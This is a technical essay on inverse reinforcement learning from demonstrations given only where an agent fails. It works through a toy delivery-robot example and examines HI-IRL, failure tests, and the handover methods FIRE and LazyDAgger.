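# Learning a reward function from human demonstrations given only where an agent fails

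## Rewards, demonstrations and what it means to recover an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, from behaviour that the observer assumes to be good under that rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL is attractive because, for many tasks, people find it easier to demonstrate the behaviour than to write the rule. Many adults can drive, for example, but hardly anyone could write a formula that separates good driving from bad.

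The scarce resource is the person's time. The person can either perform the whole task repeatedly, or watch the agent try and then demonstrate only the parts it gets wrong. The second procedure seems to take less time. It is harder to judge whether it reveals as much about what the person wants, partly because "what the person wants" has several possible formal definitions.

IRL is a form of imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) divides that field into copying behaviour directly and learning the hidden objective behind it. Learning the objective is harder, and the main reason to do it is that a reward function can in principle guide an agent in circumstances where nobody has demonstrated anything, while a copied policy fits the circumstances in which the person acted.

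### A small navigation task

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), transition probabilities that give the chance of reaching each next state from a given state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In IRL the agent typically knows everything except r.

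Suppose a delivery robot starts at a dock and has to reach a desk. It can go through a hall directly to the desk, or cross a rug into a side room and go from there to the desk. Once it reaches the desk, it stays there. The building's owner wants parcels at the desk and strongly dislikes wheels on the rug, so the reward is 1 for each step at the desk, −5 for each step on the rug and 0 for each step anywhere else.

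A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. On this floor plan there is only one real decision, at the dock. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted reward:

V(π) = (1 − γ) · E[r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …]

The sum begins with the first state after the start, and the factor (1 − γ) turns it into a weighted average. Both conventions come from *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a paper about an agent that receives a demonstration only when its behaviour is noticeably worse than the person's.

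The same quantity has a more useful form. The occupancy vector η of a policy lists how much discounted time the policy spends in each state. With γ = 0.9, the route through the hall spends 0.1 in the hall and 0.9 at the desk. The route over the rug spends 0.1 on the rug, 0.09 in the side room and 0.81 at the desk. If r is a vector too, with one entry per state, then

V(π) = r · η

so the hall route is worth 0.9 and the rug route is worth −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31. Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one under the true reward. A robot that takes the rug has a regret of 0.59. The occupancy vector depends on the building and the policy, the reward vector depends on the person, and value is linear in each. Much of the theory of IRL rests on that separation.

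### Why behaviour underdetermines the reward

Suppose the owner demonstrates the hall route and the robot assumes that the demonstration is optimal. The robot then has to work out which rewards would make that route optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the absurd case of a reward that is zero everywhere, since, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal for that reward. Under it, the hall route is worth no more than the route over the rug.

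Excluding the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the demonstration. Suppose the robot knows every number except x, the reward of the rug. The hall route is worth 0.9 and the rug route 0.81 + 0.1x, so the demonstrated hall route is optimal whenever x is at most 0.9. The demonstration therefore fits an owner who hates the robot driving over the rug, one who does not care, and one who mildly enjoys it, because the hall route is shorter. The feasible set is the set of rewards that the data do not rule out. If the owner always acts optimally, repeating this demonstration a thousand times does not shrink that set. Researchers call IRL ill-posed because demonstrations can leave many rewards feasible.

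Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that neither rescaling the reward nor potential shaping changes the optimal policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Other differences in the reward do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, such as the rug.

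### Two models of the demonstrator

People do not act optimally, and an algorithm that assumes they do cannot account for mistakes in a demonstration. Most methods therefore model the demonstrator as tending to choose high-reward behaviour, with some randomness. Two such models are relevant here.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the model that gives their paper its title. It describes each state by a list of features φ (on the rug, at the desk, and so on) and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights w. The probability of a whole trajectory ξ then rises exponentially with its total reward:

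P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory, and Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add to one. To fit the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess and computes how often each feature would occur under the model. It raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the demonstrations, lowers the weight of any that occurs less often, and repeats until the counts match.

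Matching feature counts is a sensible target because, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy with the demonstrator's (discounted) counts earns the demonstrator's return, whatever the true weights are. Many distributions over trajectories may match the counts, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the most random of them, which adds no assumption beyond the data. When actions have random outcomes, Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant based on causal entropy, since the original form is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

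In the robot's building, this tie-breaking produces a reward that favors the hall route but can't identify the rug as the reason. If each state has its own feature, every trajectory ends at the desk, and all weights start at zero, the model initially assigns each route a probability of one half. After the owner demonstrates the hall route, the first update raises the weight of the hall and lowers the weights of the rug and the side room by the same amount, and every later update does the same. The only route the owner avoided passes through both the rug and the side room, so the demonstration gives no basis for penalizing them differently, and the harmless side room ends up with the same penalty as the rug. The weights also keep growing in magnitude as long as the fitting continues, because the owner always takes the hall in the data and the model's probability for that route never quite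 reaches one.

The other model works one decision at a time. Write Q∗(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ∗):

π(a | s) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ∗(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′

The number β expresses how close to optimal the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows without limit the expert becomes optimal (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The Boltzmann-rational expert judges an action by its best continuation, while the maximum-entropy model gives extra probability to an action that opens up many tolerable routes.

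An expert who errs in this way reveals more about the reward than a perfect expert does. With β = 5, an owner who scores the rug at −5 takes the hall about 95 per cent of the time, and an owner who scores it at 0 takes the hall about 61 per cent of the time. Both prefer the hall, so they would be indistinguishable if they never erred, but their error rates differ. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the general version in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Complete knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational policy determines how the true reward ranks all policies in that environment, whereas complete knowledge of the optimal policies usually determines only which policies rank highest.

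The advantage depends on people erring in the way the formula describes. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong value of β does little harm, because it only rescales the learned reward and does not change the ranking of policies. That guarantee does not hold for any other departure from the model. For example, an owner who crosses the rug out of habit, or because the hall door sticks, is not making Boltzmann errors, and the learned reward will represent the habit as a preference.

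### Full and targeted demonstrations

In a full demonstration, a person performs the whole task, from a start state to the final goal. A targeted demonstration, which some papers call a partial demonstration, covers only the part on which the agent failed. If the robot drives onto the rug, the owner could show it the entire way from dock to desk, or show it only the turn from the dock into the hall and let it carry on from there. Failure needs its own definition, but for now it means behaviour that is bad enough, by some stated test, to call for help.

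In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) give three arguments for targeted demonstrations. In their method, the person also marks states that the agent must pass through. First, they argue that full demonstrations leave data sparse where the agent needs them most, because people usually record them without regard to which parts of the task are hard to learn. In their example of parking a car in a narrow slot, driving along the road is easy and finding the turning point is hard, yet the turning point takes up only a moment of each recording. Second, some interactive methods assume an expert who keeps supplying demonstrations throughout training, which may be impractical for a person with other work to do. Third, after a few demonstrations the agent can already perform much of the task, so demonstrating those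 parts again wastes effort.

The arguments from sparsity and burden are hard to dispute, but they concern how much effort demonstrations take and where they are collected more than what they contain. The argument from redundancy is less secure, because whether targeted demonstrations leave out anything useful depends on the aim. Demonstrations of a stretch the agent already drives well are redundant if the aim is to improve its driving there, but not necessarily if the aim is to learn the reward. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, further recordings of the owner choosing between hall and rug would sharpen the estimate of how bad the rug is, even though the robot already takes the hall correctly.

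### Three standards of success

The least demanding standard is low regret on the training task. In the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, the agent must do almost as well as the person would, with a shortfall below some tolerance ε that the person accepts. An agent can meet this standard while learning almost nothing about the reward. Amin and colleagues give the limiting case, in which the same task repeats forever. The agent can then copy a single demonstration and behave optimally from that point on, while the reward stays as ambiguous as it was at the start.

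A stricter standard is low regret on new tasks, where the layout, starting point or immediate goal has changed but the person's underlying reward has not. The strength of a claim to meet this standard depends on which tasks were tested. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure the worst regret across a set of environments with different dynamics, using a definition of value that includes an entropy bonus.

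The strictest standard is recovery of the reward up to behavioural equivalence. Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every task considered. Amin and colleagues consider a broad class of tasks, in which the transition probabilities can vary and each task can add a known reward of its own to the person's. They prove that two state rewards are equivalent in this class exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. Adding a constant c to the reward preserves the ranking of policies because the entries of an occupancy vector sum to one, so every policy's value rises by c. Conversely, if two rewards differ by more than a constant, the gap in reward between some pair of states is different under each. Suppose the agent must choose between staying forever in one of these states or the other. A task reward that offsets an amount between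 the two gaps then makes one state optimal under the first reward and the other state optimal under the second.

This definition is stricter than Gleave and Toyer's list of harmless differences because it does not treat a change of scale as harmless. Doubling the person's reward doesn't change the optimal policy when that is the only reward, but it does change the trade-off when a task adds a reward of its own. The meaning of "recovers the reward" therefore depends on which tasks the equivalence covers.

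The robot example shows that a learned reward can meet one standard and fail others. Suppose the robot has learned that the desk is worth 1 and everything else, including the rug, is worth 0. On the training plan it takes the hall, as the owner would, and its regret is zero. Then someone rearranges the building so that the rug opens directly onto the desk, while the hall leads there only through the side room. The robot now crosses the rug because that route is shorter. The owner would have gone through the hall, for a value of 0.81 against the robot's 0.4. The robot therefore has a regret of 0.41 on the new task, despite performing perfectly in training. The learned reward differs from the true one only in the value of the rug, so the two are not behaviourally equivalent either.

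Another variation shows how the two stricter standards differ. The robot learns a rug reward of −2, which has the right sign but is too mild, and a third task on the rearranged plan gives a bonus of 3 for a step on the rug, perhaps because a parcel there needs scanning.

| What the robot has learned | Regret, training plan | Regret, rearranged plan | Regret, rearranged plan with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
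| Rug 0, desk 1, others 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Rug −2, desk 1, others 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| True reward plus 2 in every state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the middle row passes the training test and one transfer test but has the wrong reward. Someone who watched it only on the first two plans would have had no reason to correct it.

Beyond the toy building, Skalse and Abate show that even if a learner knows the demonstrator's policy in one environment perfectly, some feasible rewards are as far from the truth as the paper's distance measure allows once the transition probabilities change in any state by any amount. The same holds if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions make no difference. These are worst cases over rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state together. A learner that knows which few features matter can face much less ambiguity.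 Villin and colleagues assume such a learner, and they cite earlier results that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity left by one environment. Likewise, a single demonstration of the route through the hall in the rearranged building would lower the upper limit on the feasible rug reward from 0.9 to −0.9.

The stricter aim also calls for different data. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish learning a reward from learning a good policy, and they observe that the two can diverge when the learner chooses its own queries. Once the learner knows that one action is worse than another in some state, it may need no more data there to act well, even if it has little idea how much worse the action is. A person who demonstrates only after failures likewise provides no more data once the behaviour is acceptable. The tests that Pan and colleagues ran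 also measured how well the agent acted. In their grid worlds, they started the trained agent from new positions, kept the destination used in training, and counted the steps it took. Good results there are evidence of competent behaviour close to the training task, but they don't show whether the learned reward would still work if the destination moved.

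## Running the basic procedure with subgoals and subtasks

Pan and colleagues call their method Human-Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning (HI-IRL). The agent attempts the task one subtask at a time, a person demonstrates the subtasks it fails, and an algorithm refits the reward to all the data collected so far. The cycle repeats until the agent can complete the whole task.

### One cycle, step by step

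The person begins with full demonstrations of the task. One or two are enough, because maximum entropy IRL only has to fit a rough first reward.

The person then names the subgoals, the states the agent must pass through on its way to the final goal. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent moving from one room to another. Its routes may start and finish in different places, but they all use the exit between the rooms, so the exit is a subgoal. A subtask runs from one subgoal to the next. The first subtask begins at the start and the last ends at the final goal, so two subgoals give three subtasks.

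The paper defines a subgoal both as a state that nearly every expert trajectory includes and as a state that lies on every possible trajectory from the start to the goal. On the delivery robot's training plan, the hall meets only the first definition, because the owner always goes that way but the robot can also reach the desk over the rug. By naming the hall as a subgoal, the owner therefore reveals a preference. The robot would learn nothing new from a subgoal that no route can avoid, because it could identify such states itself from the full table of transition probabilities that HI-IRL gives the agent.

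Next, the agent starts from a random state and heads for each subgoal in turn, following the policy that the current reward implies. Each subtask has a step limit. If the shortest path from state sᵢ to subgoal sⱼ takes m steps and the person allows k extra, the agent fails, or "struggles" in the method's terms, when it has not reached sⱼ within m + k steps. Pan and colleagues tune k, setting it to 20 for hard tasks and 5 for easy ones. With k = 5, if the shortest path takes 12 steps, the agent fails if it has not arrived after 17.

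An implementer has to choose where the shortest path starts. In the paper's formal definition of struggling, it starts at the beginning of the subtask, but in the paper's description of the attempt, it starts at the state where the whole attempt began. With the second choice, a delay in one subtask leaves less slack for the next, so the person may end up demonstrating a subtask that the agent performs well.

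When the agent fails a subtask, the person gives a targeted demonstration of it, from its first state to its subgoal. For example, if the task runs from A through subgoals B and C to D, and the agent gets from A to B but not from B to C, the person demonstrates only the stretch from B to C. This recording joins the full demonstrations in one data set, and the agent's failed attempt goes into another. Pan and colleagues considered letting the agent retry until it succeeded by chance and using that attempt as the demonstration. They rejected this because success could take very long in a large state space, and because a path found by chance may still be a poor one.

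Finally, the algorithm refits the reward to both data sets. It looks for a reward under which the agent's visits to each state match those in the demonstrations, while an added term pushes the agent's behaviour away from the failed attempts. In the paper's version, a neural network takes an image of the state and outputs that state's reward. Each refit starts from the previous network, and the agent then tries the subtasks again under the new reward.

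The struggle test counts only steps. The delivery robot needs two steps to reach the desk through the hall and three over the rug. Even with the smaller threshold of five extra steps, it could cross the rug on every delivery without prompting a demonstration.

### What the experiments compared

Pan and colleagues tried the method in four simulated environments: three grid worlds, of 12×12, 16×16 and 32×32 cells, and a car-parking task with about 5,000 states. In the grid worlds, the agent can move in four directions or stay in place. In the parking task, each state combines the car's position and orientation, and the car can move forward or back, rotate left or right, or stay in place (Pan and colleagues list these actions in a workshop version of the paper). The car has to stop at a particular state near the slot, or it will hit something when it turns. All four environments contain subgoals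 that the agent cannot avoid.

They compared HI-IRL with three baselines.

| Method | What the agent attempts | What the person provides after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| HI-IRL | Subtasks between named subgoals | A demonstration of the failed subtask |
| Interactive, no subgoals | The whole task | A full demonstration |
| Interactive, random subgoals | Subtasks between randomly chosen states | A demonstration of the failed subtask |
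| Offline maximum entropy IRL | Nothing during training | Nothing: all demonstrations are full and come first |

The three interactive methods began with one demonstration drawn at random from the pool that the offline method used. All four methods used the same learning rate and number of iterations. In the grid-world test, the agent started somewhere in the top left region and had to reach the destination used in training. Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent on the same test task five times and plotted the average number of steps it took against the number of demonstration steps it had received. A good method reaches a low step count after few demonstration steps.

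In the grid worlds, they report that HI-IRL learned the test task from fewer demonstration steps than the alternatives, and that the offline method did worst. Random subgoals worked on the 12×12 grid but not on the 16×16 grid. Their explanation is that a randomly chosen state sometimes falls close to a real subgoal, in which case the method performs much like HI-IRL. This is more likely on a small grid.

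Results on the 32×32 grid were more mixed. Early in training, the HI-IRL agent took slightly more steps to finish the test task than the agent that received a full demonstration after each failure. It later performed about as well, with fewer demonstration steps. The slow start is plausibly because a targeted demonstration leaves most of a large map without new data, while a full one covers states from one end of the map to the other. In the parking task, Pan and colleagues report that HI-IRL reached near-optimal performance with fewer demonstrations than any baseline needed.

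### How much the results support

The comparison with the offline method is the least informative of the three. Pan and colleagues suggest that this method did worse because it had much more data and may have needed more iterations, which means it may have been undertrained. More demonstrations of optimal behaviour should not make a fully fitted reward worse, so the poor result probably reflects the optimisation more than the data. HI-IRL also refits its network in every cycle, starting from the previous weights. If the fixed number of iterations applied to each refit, HI-IRL received several times as many updates in total as the offline method. The offline method also had no failed attempts to learn from. The gap therefore combines the effects of interaction, negative examples and any extra training, and the experiment provides no way to separate them.

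The baseline with full demonstrations after each failure is a better comparison, because it too is interactive and differs mainly in having no subgoals. Compared with this baseline, the results suggest that demonstrating only the failed subtask led to similar performance with fewer demonstration steps on these maps. The step count doesn't include the effort of choosing the subgoals, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge as extra information that their method requires. As they describe the procedure, they repeated only the test five times, not the training. Averaging over the repetitions reduces chance variation in the test runs, but not the variation from which demonstration came first or which states became the random subgoals. This variation matters most for the random-subgoal method, where one bad draw could account for the failure on the 16×16 grid.

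Pan and colleagues generated all the demonstrations with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A human expert supplied only the subgoals and the test starting points. This avoids the main practical difficulties of targeted demonstrations, which are that a person may hesitate when taking over from the agent, drive the same stretch differently on two days, or misjudge whether the agent needs help. The algorithm also makes no mistakes, so its demonstrations lack the informative errors of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

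Using shortest paths also limits what the tests could reveal about the reward. The demonstrator minimised steps, and both the struggle test and the final measure counted them. In the grid worlds, the agent couldn't enter cells with obstacles, and nothing in those tasks corresponds to the rug, which the agent can cross quickly but the person wants it to avoid. An agent that had learned only to reach a given cell quickly would therefore have scored perfectly.

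Pan and colleagues knew what the demonstrator was minimising, so they could have checked the learned reward more directly by comparing it with a fixed penalty per step, or by moving the destination and measuring regret there. They reported neither check, so the paper's claim that its method learns "the underlying reward function" more efficiently goes beyond its evidence.

### Whether subgoals should have a higher reward

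Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for collecting extra demonstrations around subgoals. They consider it intuitive that, if two trajectories differ only in their last state, one ending at a subgoal is more probable than one ending at an ordinary state. Under the maximum entropy model, a more probable trajectory has a higher total reward, so the subgoal must have a higher reward than the ordinary state. They add that matching the demonstrations' feature counts makes the final policy favour states that appear often in the demonstrations, and that these states typically get higher rewards. They conclude that people must demonstrate more around the critical states to make sure those states have higher rewards.

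The comparison between the two trajectories holds only for a subtask, where the whole aim is to reach the subgoal. In the full task, the person passes through the subgoal without stopping. The claim about frequency fails if, for example, the owner of the delivery robot records one full demonstration through the hall and nine targeted demonstrations of the turn from the dock into the hall. The hall then appears in ten recordings and the desk in one, even though the owner wants parcels at the desk.

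A state's weight changes only when its count in the recordings differs from its count in runs of the current model, so extra recordings near a subgoal raise the subgoal's reward only if they create such a difference. The difference can come from the person's choices or from the recordings and the model's runs starting or stopping in different places.

#### Matching where the runs start

Suppose the robot keeps getting stuck in the side room, and the owner records nine targeted demonstrations from there to the desk and one full demonstration from the dock. If every model run starts at the dock, the side room appears much more often in the recordings than in the model's runs, and the hall much less often. When all weights are zero, the model chooses each route from the dock half the time, and the first update is +0.4 for the side room and −0.4 for the hall. The algorithm would learn to favour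 the side room only because most of the recordings began there.

If nine in ten model runs also start in the side room, the first update becomes −0.05 for the side room and +0.05 for the hall, and these signs agree with the owner's one real choice. HI-IRL matches the starting points in this way because its fitting algorithm calculates the distribution of starting states from the demonstrations. Other methods match them one state at a time. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work that compares the expert's path after a given state with runs of the learned policy from the same state.

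#### Matching where the runs stop

Targeted demonstrations also vary in length, but HI-IRL's equations add up the model's visits over time without stating how long a run lasts. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) report in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier maximum entropy algorithms supported only demonstrations of equal length. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the model's visits, which the original author confirmed to them, and that calculating the visits exactly improved the learned reward.

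The table continues the example of the nine recordings that stop at the hall. It gives the first update to each weight when all weights start at zero, there is no discounting, and complete runs end on arrival at the desk. The first row uses ten full demonstrations. The other rows use one full and nine targeted demonstrations, and differ only in how the algorithm treats them.

| Treatment of the recordings | Hall | Rug | Side room | Desk |
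|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full demonstrations | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Targeted, but every model run continues to the desk | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Targeted, and nine in ten model runs stop after one move | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Targeted, with each choice scored under a policy for the whole task | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The hall's reward rises by the same amount in every row because the owner always goes through the hall and the model does so only half the time. Concentrating the recordings there does not increase this update. In the second row, the desk's update becomes a penalty because most of the recordings stop before they reach it. The hall now looks better relative to the desk than it did with full demonstrations, but only because of where the owner stopped recording.

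Stopping the model's runs at the same point removes the penalty on the desk but introduces another distortion. When a run lasts one move, the algorithm can explain the owner's turn only by the rewards of the hall and the rug, as if the owner never looked further ahead. It therefore attributes the turn almost entirely to a low reward for the rug. That happens to be correct in this building, but an owner who liked the rug and hated the side room would have made the same recordings.

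The last row avoids both problems. It relies on a formula that Gleave and Toyer give for the probability of a trajectory fragment τ:

P(τ) = I(s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π(a₁ | s₁) · …

Here I is the distribution of starting states, T gives the transition probabilities and π is the demonstrator's policy. Only the factors in π depend on the reward. Starting a recording at a chosen place changes I, and stopping it early removes some factors, but neither changes what the remaining choices imply about the reward. This requires π to be the policy for the whole task, so that the value of a turn includes everything that follows it. The targeted demonstrations then produce exactly the same update as the full ones, because the turn at the dock is the only decision in the building.

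An algorithm can accept demonstrations of different lengths without meeting this condition. The model that Snoswell and colleagues use spreads probability over trajectories of every length up to a maximum, so a recording that the person deliberately cut short counts as evidence about which trajectories the person prefers. In the robot's building, nine recordings stop at the hall for every one that continues to the desk. The best fit of such a model gives the desk a weight of about −2.2 (−ln 9), even though the owner wants the parcels taken there.

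#### States that every route must pass

The hall in this example is a subgoal only because the owner always chooses it. If a door stood just before the desk, both routes would pass through it exactly once. The door's weight would then add the same amount to the total for every complete route and cancel out of the probability formula, so no number of full demonstrations could raise it.

In a grid world, however, an agent that moves almost at random often won't reach the door within the length of a recording, while the demonstrator always does. If the model's runs stop when the recordings stop, the fit raises the door's weight even though starts and lengths match. The higher weight helps the agent by making it go to the door, but it is poor evidence that the person values being there. The final destination lies outside the recordings, so the algorithm can credit movement toward it only to the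 door. Under a policy for the whole task, a reward at the destination could explain the same behaviour without any reward at the door.

Uneven collection can still cause problems even with matching. If the reward model is too simple to explain everything the person does, it will fit most accurately where there are the most recordings, which in failure-based collection is where the agent has been weakest. The learned reward may then describe the difficult parts of the task well and the easy parts badly.

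#### What an inflated subgoal can do

Too high a reward at a subgoal can also harm the agent's behaviour, because the agents in these experiments can stay in place. Suppose the destination is worth 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and ten steps worth 0 lie between the subgoal and the destination. In the normalised units used for the delivery robot, leaving the subgoal is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and staying there forever is worth the subgoal's reward per step. Any subgoal reward above about 0.35 therefore makes it optimal to stay at the subgoal. Potential shaping would avoid this problem because it subtracts the reward it added for reaching a state when the agent leaves, whereas raising the state's reward does not. The trained agents evidently didn't get stuck this way often enough to spoil the results, but the subgoal argument doesn't rule it out.

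In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) instead include features in the reward function that record which subtasks the agent has already finished. The same state can then have different rewards before and after the agent completes a subtask, so the agent can be rewarded for reaching a subgoal without having a reason to stay there. They argue that sequential tasks such as assembly require this kind of memory, because the best action depends on what the agent has already done. With few demonstrations (they mention five), agents learned faster from these rewards than from those produced by ordinary IRL.

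The random-subgoal baseline in Pan and colleagues' experiments, which collects extra demonstrations around arbitrary states, doesn't settle whether real subgoals deserve their higher rewards. Its failure on the 16×16 grid fits their explanation that useful demonstrations have to come from critical states, but it fits the collection-bias explanation equally well. If demonstrations raise the reward wherever they cluster, random subgoals will raise it in random places and mislead the agent.

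A more direct test would be to fit a reward function to the same recordings twice, once with the original procedure and once scoring each choice under a policy for the whole task, and then compare the rewards at the subgoals. A behavioural test would be to move the destination to the near side of a door, because an agent that had learned to value the door itself might walk past the new destination to reach the door.

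## Deciding what counts as a failure and where the correction starts

HI-IRL's step limit is one way to decide that an agent has failed. Whatever test is used, the person gives demonstrations only where it flags a failure, so the reward is learned without demonstrations for any fault the test misses. Tests also differ in how much the supervisor has to know beforehand.

### Tests with a formula

When failure means exceeding a step limit, the supervisor only has to name the subgoals and choose how many steps to allow beyond the shortest path, which a computer can find from the map. Nobody has to watch the agent or judge its route, so the test takes little effort and is repeatable. It suits tasks where all that matters is arriving promptly.

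Amin and colleagues instead test the value of the agent's policy. The agent proposes a policy π for each task, and the person counts a mistake if its regret against the best policy π∗ exceeds the tolerance ε:

V(π∗) − V(π) > ε

The test directly fits the aim of performing well on the task, but it demands more of the person, who has to judge a whole policy, including its behaviour in situations a single run might not reach. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the person only has to answer yes or no, without estimating the loss. They add that if the person doesn't realise a policy is suboptimal, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is fair if the aim is to avoid surprising the person, but less so if it is to learn the reward, because an owner who dislikes the robot crossing the rug still does even if they never saw it happen.

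In practice, the person usually sees one run, and its total reward depends partly on luck. Amin and colleagues therefore also give a test for single actions. The agent errs if it takes an action a in state s for which

Q∗(s, a) < V∗(s) − ε

Here V∗(s) is the highest Q∗ of any action in s, which is the value of acting optimally from there. The person has to know roughly how much value a single action loses if the agent acts optimally afterwards, but the test identifies the state where the agent went wrong.

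The two value tests are related because a policy's regret is the discounted sum of the gaps V∗ − Q∗ for the actions it takes. A single gap above ε therefore means that the policy loses more than ε when it starts from that state. A policy can also lose more than ε when every gap is small, because the gaps add up. The table applies the three tests to the delivery robot, with ε = 0.2 and five extra steps allowed. In the second row, the robot also has the option of waiting in the hall.

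| Behaviour | Step limit | Policy's value loss | Single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the rug on every delivery | Passes | Fails (0.59) | Fails (0.59) |
| Enters the hall and waits there forever | Fails | Fails (0.9) | Passes (0.1 per step) |
| Crosses the rug from the dock, but starts nine deliveries in ten from the hall | Passes | Passes (0.059) | Fails (0.59) |

Each step of waiting lowers the achievable return by only 0.1, because the robot could still go straight to the desk afterwards. Each of these steps therefore passes the single-action test, even though together they mean the delivery is never made. A tolerance below 0.1 would flag the waiting, but it would also flag a brief pause. In general, a policy can pass the test on every action and still lose up to ε/(1 − γ), which here is ten times the tolerance.

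In the last row, the policy test misses the fault because it averages over deliveries and the robot seldom starts at the dock. Missing it is acceptable if the robot will never make any other deliveries. The single-action test is better here for learning the reward, because it prompts a demonstration of the one choice that reveals the owner's dislike of the rug.

### Leaving the decision to a person or a predictor

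The person can also watch the agent and take over at will. This requires no formula for failure and can catch any fault the person can see, including ones nobody thought to specify. But the person doesn't state their criterion, so whoever analyses the data for reward learning has to guess why they took over.

Watching an agent for failures is also tiring. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) note in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that the expert must stay vigilant for an unknown number of runs and react quickly enough to take control. Their system, FIRE, trains a classifier to score how closely the agent's current state and action resemble the expert's. After n consecutive scores below 0.5, the agent stops and asks the expert whether it is going to fail.

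If the person agrees, they take control and n stays the same. If they disagree, n rises by one, which makes the system more permissive. If the person has to stop the robot unprompted, n falls by three, because Ablett and colleagues consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm. On average, n holds steady when there are three false alarms for every miss.

In three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with FIRE reached success rates above 80 per cent within 50 minutes of running time. FIRE's failure predictions were better than chance in most cases, but they didn't improve consistently with more data, and a method based on disagreement among ten policies sometimes did better. Ablett and colleagues estimate that n has to be at least 30 to 50, depending on the task, for the predictions to be right more often than not. Their episodes last only 70 or 80 steps, so the warning can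 come late. A brief fault, such as crossing a rug, would not trigger a warning at all.

FIRE also measures how unfamiliar the behaviour is rather than how bad it is, so an agent that finds an equally good route nobody demonstrated may get low scores. The supervisor doesn't need to know any values in advance, but still has to judge whether each warning is correct and catch the failures the predictor misses.

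#### The cost of switching control

Each handover takes time, whoever or whatever triggers it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, D is the number of actions the person performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and 20 actions. Two takeovers of ten actions each involve the same number of actions but only four switches. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

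LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger, which gives the supervisor control while a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger starts takeovers the same way, but ends them by comparing the supervisor's actual action with the one the robot would have taken. The robot regains control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold, so takeovers are fewer and longer.

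Hoque and colleagues compared the two rules on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials per rule. LazyDAgger's rule led to eight successes, with 21 switches and 43 supervisor actions, compared with two successes, 53 switches and 34 actions for SafeDAgger's. By the formula, the longer takeovers were less of a burden if a switch took more than about 0.3 times as long as an action. Longer takeovers may also suit reward learning because each recording contains more of the person's choices, but Hoque and colleagues didn't test this. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is reasonable when the robot calls for help but not when the person has to decide when to step in.

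A fixed trigger can also become outdated as the agent improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a scheduler that learns during training when to leave the robot's policy in control and when to switch to one of two automated helpers. The scheduler also sets aside periods without help, which show what the policy can do alone. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the average human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a method that relied on a human operator. But one helper follows an earlier demonstration and the other a programmed plan, so their corrections provide no new evidence about what the person wants.

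### Where the correction starts

Amin and colleagues give two reasons against the most obvious response to a failure flagged by a test, which is for the person to perform the task again from the beginning. The person's run may never reach the state where the agent erred, so it may have nothing to do with the error. The comparison between the two runs may also favour the agent, because the person can spot the error only in those of the agent's runs that reach that state, and those runs may have been lucky.

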